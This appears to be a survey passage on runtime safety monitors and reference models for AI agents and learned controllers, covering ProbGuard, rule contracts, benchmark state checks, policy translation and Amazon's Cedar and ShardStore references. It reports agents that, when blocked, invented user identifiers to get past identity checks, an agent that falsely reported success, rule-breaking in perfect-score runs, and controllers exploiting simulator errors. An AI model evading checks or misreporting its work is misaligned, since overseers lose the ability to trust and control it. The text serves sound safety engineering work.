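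*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene before the agent breaks a rule. It uses past runs to learn a Markov chain over simplified states of the agent and its surroundings. While the agent works, the monitor estimates the probability that the rest of the run will be safe and intervenes if this falls below a chosen threshold. Suppose a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that only checks the rule would detect the violation after ten minutes, but one that predicts it could prompt the agent to turn back sooner.

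The main results come from different tests:

| Method | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household tasks in ten hazard categories | Hazards in 0–79% of tasks, depending on category; 59% of safe tasks completed | No hazards; 54% of safe tasks completed |
| Contracts | 280 customer-service tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% of forbidden tasks blocked; 91% of permitted tasks completed | 98% blocked; 90% completed |
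| MENTOR | 57 retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini | 21% chance of success in all five attempts | 40% |
| ProbGuard, asking the agent to reconsider | Household tasks | Baseline | 65% less unsafe behaviour; 80% of the baseline's completed tasks |
| ProbGuard, halting the agent | Household tasks | Baseline | 94% less unsafe behaviour; fewer tasks completed |

These numbers can't be used to rank the methods. AgentSpec's developers wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows that the rule language can express those rules, but not that they would catch new hazards. In a separate test on program code, one of the rules flagged 24 harmless programs.

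The contracts' result stayed at 98% when the researchers switched to a weaker model. Putting the procedure in the agent's prompt instead achieved 94% with the stronger model but only 45% with the weaker one. However, contracts can detect only the problems they were written to cover. They detected about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in coverage.

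MENTOR's benefit varied with the agent. On the same retail tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 23% to 26% with MENTOR, a change within the margin of error. ProbGuard has no published test on customer service. In driving simulations, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. Because ProbGuard learns its model from past runs, its estimates may be wrong if the agent or its tasks change.

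Some evidence suggests that blocking unsafe actions can leave agents able to do very little useful work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment on τ-bench in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they looked for other unsafe ways to proceed, and some invented user identifiers to get past the identity check.

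The contract results look much better, perhaps because a rejected agent can receive a message naming the required next step. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With it, GPT-5 followed the rules in every run and completed 70.6% of tasks, up from 66.1%. These findings suggest that results depend heavily on what the agent can do after a rejection, but the tests used different models and tasks. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims in their review.

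### Comparing the final database with the expected one

A simulated shop can also serve as the reference, as in *τ-bench*, which gives each agent a customer-service database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the benchmark compares the database's final state with a target state. An agent may look up either the customer or the order first, as long as the final database is right.

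This comparison can be precise. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks that reports every field in which the final state differs from the expected one, so it can detect a duplicate ticket or an insurance change with the wrong date. For 30 of the tasks, the database can't show everything that matters, so the benchmark also checks the agent's reply against a written criterion, such as not revealing a hotel's confidential classification.

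Checking the state also exposes false reports of success. In an example from *OfficePrism* (2026), a user asked an agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent stored text in a field that should have held true or false. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success. But the software treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. Only a check of the stored value's type revealed the mistake.

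Comparing final database states misses harmful steps that leave the final state unchanged. If an agent refunds customer 310 without checking the person's identity, and the person is customer 310, the database looks the same as it would after a proper refund. It also looks the same if the agent reads another customer's records along the way. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that the agent broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them.

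The effect of checking rules as well as outcomes depends on which rules are included. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 τ²-bench runs by four models against 37 rules from the benchmark's policies. Judged by outcomes alone, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the type of business. When they also required that no attempt break a rule, its score fell to 0% for every type of business. But nearly all its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. A count of violations is a poor measure of danger because it gives the same weight to writing a message in the wrong turn, which is probably harmless, and skipping an identity check, which may not be.

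Comparing final states is mainly useful for testing agents before deployment. With a live request, the comparison comes too late to protect the customer, and the correct result is seldom known in advance. Rules about individual steps can work both in testing and in deployment.

### Translating a policy into rules

All the rule-based methods depend on a person or model translating a written policy into formal rules, and translation errors can cause false alarms. In one VIGIL example, a skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

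Temporal operators are another source of mistakes. If "no refund until the customer's identity is confirmed" is written with the "until" operator, the rule also requires the confirmation to happen, so a conversation in which the customer only asked about opening hours would violate it. For such rules, Anand and colleagues use "weak until", which forbids the action until the condition is met but doesn't require the condition ever to be met.

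A translation can follow the formal language's grammar and still mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%.

Newer systems do better. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Of the translations by the paper's own agent, 87.2% passed Lean's check, and 57.7% both passed and were faithful to the original. Some of that gap came from mistakes by the language model that graded the translations. When GPT-5.2 graded two models released after it, a review found that only 4 of its 54 rejections were real translation errors. Neither study covers company policies,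 which are often vaguer than mathematics but may need simpler formulas.

One way to find these errors, used in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), is to have a model translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the system looks for the step that went wrong and repairs it. In tests on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rules that failed the check had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. But both formal versions can contain the same mistake. If the first translation drops "bulk", the English version and the second translation will lack it too, so someone still has to compare the English version with the original policy.

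*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a process that first splits the policy into numbered requirements. Each requirement must have a corresponding formal rule, and vice versa, which exposes missing or invented rules. A model that hasn't seen the policy then explains each rule in plain language, so it can't use the original wording to fill in something the rule left out. Finally, the process compares the rules' decisions with those of a language model that reads the policy itself. Agreement shows only that the rules match that model's interpretation of the policy.

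Anand and colleagues test their translations with examples. One model writes the rules while another invents runs and labels them as compliant or not. A program reports every disagreement, and the models revise the rules or the labels until no disagreements remain or they reach a limit. The method worked well only with strong models, and Anand and colleagues say it doesn't prove the rules correct. Xiao and colleagues have people review a plain-language version of each rule and use a solver to find rules that conflict.

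Pairs of examples are particularly good at exposing a lost word if they differ only in what that word describes. For the calendar rule, one run could move a single appointment and another fifty. A translation without "bulk" would treat both the same way, and the first run would fail the test.

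## Designing a reference and testing whether it deserves trust

A calendar rule that has lost the word "bulk" is a tiny reference with one error. A simulator or an executable model can contain many more errors, and each one may cause the monitor to raise false alarms or miss violations. Engineers at Amazon have described two references in unusual detail, one for a language that controls access to software and one for a storage system. Neither system is a learned controller, but the engineers had to make the same decisions.

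### Two small models of large systems

Developers use Cedar to write policies about who may do what in an application, for example that interns may not create new task lists. Cedar allows an action if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a production version written in Rust, a fast general-purpose language, and a model of its main parts written in Lean. The Cedar team proved properties of the model, including that a forbidding policy always overrides a permitting one. Every day, they also send millions of random policies and requests to both versions and compare the answers.

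ShardStore keeps customers' data on hard disks for Amazon's S3 storage service and finds it using an index spread across memory and disk. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) uses a hash table, a simple lookup table that most programming languages provide, as the reference for this index. The test sends the same random commands to the index and the hash table and compares them after each one.

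| | Cedar | ShardStore |
|---|---|---|
| Production code | 15,693 lines | 44,048 lines |
| Reference | 1,673 lines | 450 lines |
| Faults found | 4 during proofs, 21 in random tests | 16 |

A reference can be this short because it only has to give the right answer, while production code also has to be fast, survive crashes and give helpful error messages. A reference may also cover less. Cedar's doesn't model the parser, and with the parser excluded, the production code is about seven times as long as the reference. People can review a short program closely and use a theorem prover to prove properties of it. Disselkoen and colleagues judged that the tools for proving Rust code correct weren't yet good enough for the task.

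Simplicity also keeps the reference from repeating the system's faults. Many of ShardStore's 16 faults involved caches, disk positions or restarts, and the reference, a hash table, has none of these. One fault lost data only if a stored item barely spilled onto a second disk page, a crash then lost that page, and the item's random identifier ended in two particular bytes.

The reference models took less work than the tests built around them. Two specialists worked full-time for nine months on ShardStore's models and tests, and a third joined them for three months. The models make up about 5% of the code they produced. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cedar's random policy generator took about six months to reach a working draft. At 5,400 lines, the generator is over three times as long as Cedar's model.

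### Six design decisions

Designers must first choose which variables to compare. ShardStore's tests compare the answers to commands and the stored data, but not the amount of disk space used, so they can't detect a fault that slowly wastes space. Disk space is hard to check because the hash table doesn't use a disk and nobody has a simple rule for how much space the real system should need. Comparing too much causes false alarms. For example, a test that compared the wording of error messages would fail whenever someone reworded one. For the car by the wall, the test should compare everything the safety argument depends on, which is the position, the chosen velocity and the time between decisions.

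The designer must next decide how to translate a state of the system into a state of the reference. ShardStore may hold an item in memory or in any of thousands of places on disk, while its reference, a hash table, only records the item. When ShardStore tidies its disk, it moves a lot of data, but the translated state must stay the same, so the reference does nothing at that step. A translation that read only the disk would raise false alarms about items still in memory, and one that read everything through a cache could miss a damaged copy on disk. Random restarts reduce the second risk, because the data must then be read from disk. Mistakes in translation can be very simple. If the car reports the position of its centre and the reference takes this to be the front bumper, a car 4 m long could drive almost 2 m through the wall and pass every check.

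The next choice is the step length. If steps are too long, the monitor misses brief violations, as when the car in an earlier section touched the wall and rolled back between two readings. If steps are too short, the comparison can raise false alarms. Halfway through a command, for example, ShardStore may have written an item but not the index entry that points to it. The tests therefore wait until each command has finished.

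It is hardest to decide how much freedom a reference should permit after a failure. The tests sometimes make ShardStore's disk fail on purpose. If a command writes to the disk three times and one write fails, the other two may still take effect, and the reference hash table doesn't show which effects should remain. Requiring strict equality would cause false alarms, and the number of possible states grows too quickly to track. For these runs, Bornholt and colleagues use a looser rule that lets ShardStore return no data but never the wrong data. Because that rule could hide unrelated faults, they also run the tests with strict equality and no disk failures.

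Designers should also state the assumptions behind the reference and monitor the ones that could fail. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, work through an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles. The safety proof depends on several assumptions, including these six:

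- The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
- It moves as the model predicts, within a known error.
- Its estimates of its position relative to the pipeline are accurate enough.
- Its estimates of the distance to an obstacle are accurate enough.
- It never misses an obstacle.
- It never detects an obstacle that isn't there.

The first three assumptions always matter. If the vehicle detects no obstacle, the fourth and sixth are irrelevant, and checking them would raise needless alarms. If it does detect one, the fifth is irrelevant. Leaving out a relevant assumption is worse, because the proof may no longer apply and nobody would know. Even a relevant assumption can fail without endangering the vehicle, so a failure is a reason for caution but doesn't prove a safety violation.

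Such a list is easy to get wrong. Ruchkin and colleagues explain the logic correctly in words, but their formula swaps the last two assumptions. A monitor built from that formula would ignore missed obstacles when the vehicle detects none, which is when a missed obstacle is most dangerous.

The last decision is how fast the reference must run. Cedar's model takes 6 microseconds for a typical request, compared with 10 for the production code, so it hardly limits the number of tests. A live monitor has a stricter limit. If the car makes a decision every 0.5 s and the reference needs 0.6 s per step, the monitor is 12 s behind after a minute of driving, and its alarms come too late to prevent anything. It could keep up by checking only every second step, but it would miss violations at the steps it skips.

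### Programs that make the same mistakes

A simple reference can still be wrong in the same way as the system if the people who wrote each share a misunderstanding. In the 1980s, some engineers argued that safety-critical software would be easier to test if two teams each wrote a version, because testers could accept any output the two versions agreed on. This works only if the versions rarely produce the same wrong output.

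*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

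Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding.

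Critics blamed the students' working methods. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that a NASA-led group reached the same conclusion using 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. They also found that programs with quite different faults could fail on the same inputs. So checking that two programs share no faults isn't enough to show that they fail independently.

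Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, far more than the roughly 115 expected if their failures were independent.

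The most common mistake was a geometric one. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so it needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. The mistake changes the result on few inputs, and a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

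Using a different programming language did little to prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs in each pair failed on some inputs. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all failures. Without it, the mean for a single program would have been about 173. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one.

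A monitor that checks a controller against a reference has only two outputs to compare, so it can't take a majority vote. It reports a mismatch when they disagree and misses an error when both are wrong in the same way. Suppose each is wrong on one step in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about once in a million steps, or once every six days for a car controller that runs two steps a second. If the reference shares half of the controller's errors, both are wrong about once in 2,000 steps, or 86 times a day.

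A reference written from the same text as the system, or by the same language model, is therefore good at finding slips but poor at finding misunderstandings. Changing the language or the model helps little. Basing the reference on different information, such as measured stopping distances, works better, as does checking a property instead of calculating the answer a second time. For example, by a theorem in geometry, the smallest circle around a set of points never has a radius greater than their largest separation divided by √3. For the three points above, that limit is 1.15, so a one-line check would reject 5.05 even if every available program returned it.

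The specification's text can also be unclear. Two conditions in the anti-missile specification don't make clear which of two equivalent angles to compare, and because of rounding, the two angles sometimes give different answers. Since coding agents can produce extra versions with little effort, engineers could have several agents write the reference and treat every disagreement as a sign that the text may be unclear.

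### Replaying runs and taking measurements

The most direct way to test a reference is to compare it with the system's past behavior. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al.) describes how Amazon replaced the program that decides who may use its cloud services. The program handles a billion requests a second, and the old version had evolved for about a decade. The team derived a specification from the old version's code and documentation, proved that the specification had 52 expected properties, and proved that the new program followed it.

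The team then ran the new program on live requests while the old one still made the decisions. This exposed rare cases where the specification had missed details of the old program's behaviour. The proofs could not have revealed these cases because they showed only that the new program matched the specification. The team started with 0.1% of requests, raised the share as mismatches became rarer, and needed eight versions. The last version agreed with the old program on 10¹⁵ requests, as many as the service handles in about 12 days. Testing and validation took about a third of the four-year effort.

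Matching the old behaviour was the right goal here because customers relied on it. But a learned controller's recorded runs may contain mistakes, and a reference adjusted to fit every run will permit those mistakes. It is safer to use recordings mainly to test predictions about the plant.

Those predictions also need measurements that played no part in building the reference. Suppose a simulator assumes that a car brakes at 5 m/s², so it should stop from 20 m/s in 40 m. On a test track, the longest stop takes 44 m, and engineers lower the assumed rate to 4.5 m/s². Repeating the test at 20 m/s would now prove little, because they chose the new rate to fit those results. At 30 m/s, the simulator predicts 100 m. If the car needs 108 m, the brakes probably weaken at high speed, and no single rate is right for both speeds. Engineers could then use the lowest measured rate everywhere, at the cost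 of more false alarms at low speed, or let the rate depend on speed. (They also need to check that the simulator gives repeatable answers, as an earlier section explains.)

### Planting faults

An accurate reference can't reveal a fault if the comparison never reaches the faulty part of the system. Engineers can test for this by planting known faults, as Vortex and *SpecPilot* did. A checker that detects all of 50 planted faults could still miss up to about 6% of faults of that kind, at 95% confidence. Real faults may be harder to find, so this result is best treated as optimistic.

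In ShardStore, every test used a very large cache, so the code that handles a missing entry rarely ran. When a later change introduced a fault in that code, the tests missed it, and a colleague found it by reading the change. Once the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the fault automatically. Deliberately planting a fault in that code would have exposed the gap in the tests earlier.

Measuring which lines of code the tests run would also help, and the ShardStore team now does this, but Cedar's tests show the limits of this measure. One generator of random policies made the tests run every line. Yet in a typical run of a related generator, 35.5% of the policies' conditions were just "true" or "false", which tests very little. The Cedar team added another generator that reduced the share to 9.7%.

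Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that their random tests missed. In three cases, the generator never happened to produce an input that triggered the fault. Three involved malformed inputs, which the generator didn't produce, and three were in functions that the tests didn't call. They blame none of the nine on the model, so a better model probably wouldn't have helped find them.

Engineers can plant faults in the reference too. If they change a rule and no test fails, either the tests never use that rule or the comparison ignores its effect. They should find out which before relying on the rule.

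### Deciding which side is wrong

Ten of the 21 faults that Cedar's random tests found were differences between the model and the production code. The other 11 came from tests that needed no model, such as printing a policy and reading it back. The published list attributes two of the ten differences to errors in the production code and one to an error in the model, which rejected a valid internet address. It describes the other seven only as differences, such as two names for the same function.

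Cedar once had a function that gave the length of a piece of text, and the two versions counted differently. Neither was wrong, because nobody had specified whether to count characters, code points (numbers that stand for letters and accents) or bytes. The letter "é" is one character to a reader, but a computer may represent it as one or two code points, which take up two or three bytes in the usual encoding. The team decided that the function would confuse users and removed it.

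The reference is often at fault, as it was in many of the NutShell processor's mismatches. It accounted for 2 of the 16 faults in ShardStore. Reviewers should therefore not assume at the start that the reference is right, and should look for evidence that came from neither the reference nor the system, such as a measurement or an explanation from whoever wrote the requirement. Recording each decision also helps them notice if they are resolving nearly every mismatch by changing the reference, which turns it into a copy of the system that will soon have the same faults.

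### References written by AI

Language models can now write large formal specifications, and the best results come from checking them against something people already trust. Ng and colleagues wanted to replace Cedar's handwritten generator of random policies with one derived automatically from a specification. Their tool required the rules for valid policies in a different logical form, so Claude Opus 5.0 rewrote them as 159 relations. The team used random tests to find where the relations differed from the original rules and had the model correct the relations. Claude then proved that each relation was equivalent to the original. Lean checks every step of such proofs, so they can be trusted even though an AI wrote them.

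The tool turned the relations into about 54,500 lines of code in under a minute. Ng and colleagues could also prove that the random inputs vary enough. For example, where the settings allow it, at least 27% of the generated schemas (descriptions of an application's users and actions) contain more than one valid combination of user, action and resource.

They also used Claude to write generators and proofs for Strata, a language for proving programs correct. This work uncovered 37 faults, 9 of them in specifications. Failed proofs revealed some of those nine. An attempted proof can therefore test a specification as well as a program, but it can't show that the specification describes what people want.

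The evidence is weaker when a model works from ordinary text, because there is no trusted version for the proof to refer to. The agents that read the anti-missile specification made the same geometric mistake in three programming languages, and an agent described in an earlier section loosened a specification until the recorded runs fitted it. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking that an AI-written specification is well formed, that some system could satisfy it, that each part corresponds to a requirement, and that it agrees with observed behaviour. These checks would expose many errors, but a misreading can pass all four if no recorded run contradicts it.

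The riskiest arrangement is for one model to write the controller, the reference and the tests from the same document. In that case, someone who did none of that work should at least calculate the right answers to some difficult cases by hand. This check can still miss errors. Knight and Leveson suspect that people who design tests tend to make the same mistakes as programmers.

### When the system or the plant changes

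A correct reference may become wrong over time. Cedar's developers had to change their handwritten generator in 39 of the 41 months after its release. If the 159 relations replace the generator, the developers will have to keep the relations up to date instead, although that should be less work.

To keep its models up to date, the ShardStore team switched from specialised modelling languages to Rust, so that the engineers who change ShardStore could also change the models. The engineers also use the models in place of real components in everyday tests, so an outdated model soon causes an obvious failure. By 2021, people without a background in formal methods had last edited 18% of the lines in the test code.

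A physical plant can change even if nobody modifies it. Suppose a car's brakes weaken from 5 to 4 m/s² over a year. A fixed reference will eventually produce mismatches, and the statistical tests from an earlier section can detect the trend sooner. If engineers instead recalibrate the reference every week, it changes by only about 0.02 m/s² each time and no mismatch appears, even though the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 40 to 50 m over the year. Recalibration therefore needs a fixed limit, such as an alarm if the braking rate falls below 4.5 m/s². The control envelope also has to use the new rate, or it will allow speeds at which the car can no longer stop in time.

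Each log should record which version of the reference the monitor used. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a sudden rise in mismatches came from the controller, the plant or an update to the reference.

### Learned simulators

A neural network trained on recorded runs can predict how a plant will respond, and may do so better than equations where the physics is complicated, as with tyres on snow. Such a simulator can serve as a model monitor's reference if engineers measure its errors on separate runs and set the tolerance accordingly. It can't serve as a control envelope in the same way, because it learns what drivers did even when they broke the rules. For example, it will predict speeding if most drivers in the recordings exceed the speed limit.

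The measured errors apply only to conditions like those in the recordings. If no recorded driver braked harder than 3 m/s², the simulator's prediction for a stop at 6 m/s² is a guess, though it may look as precise as any other prediction. The monitor should therefore report "not covered" when the state or action lies outside the training data. It can also enforce fixed physical limits, for example by rejecting any prediction in which an ordinary car brakes at 20 m/s².

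Learned simulators also bring back the problem of shared mistakes. A controller and a simulator that learned from the same recordings may both be wrong about the same rare situations, and if they rely on the same network to detect objects, both will miss any pedestrian that the network misses. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating a model of the world as unquestionable truth when it depends on learned perception.

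The simulator in which a controller trained is a poor reference for checking it, because the controller may have learned to rely on the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator overestimates the tyres' grip in corners. A controller rewarded for speed will learn to corner too fast, and its cornering will still look safe in that simulator. Only a reference based on separate evidence, such as measurements of real cornering, could reveal the error before a crash.
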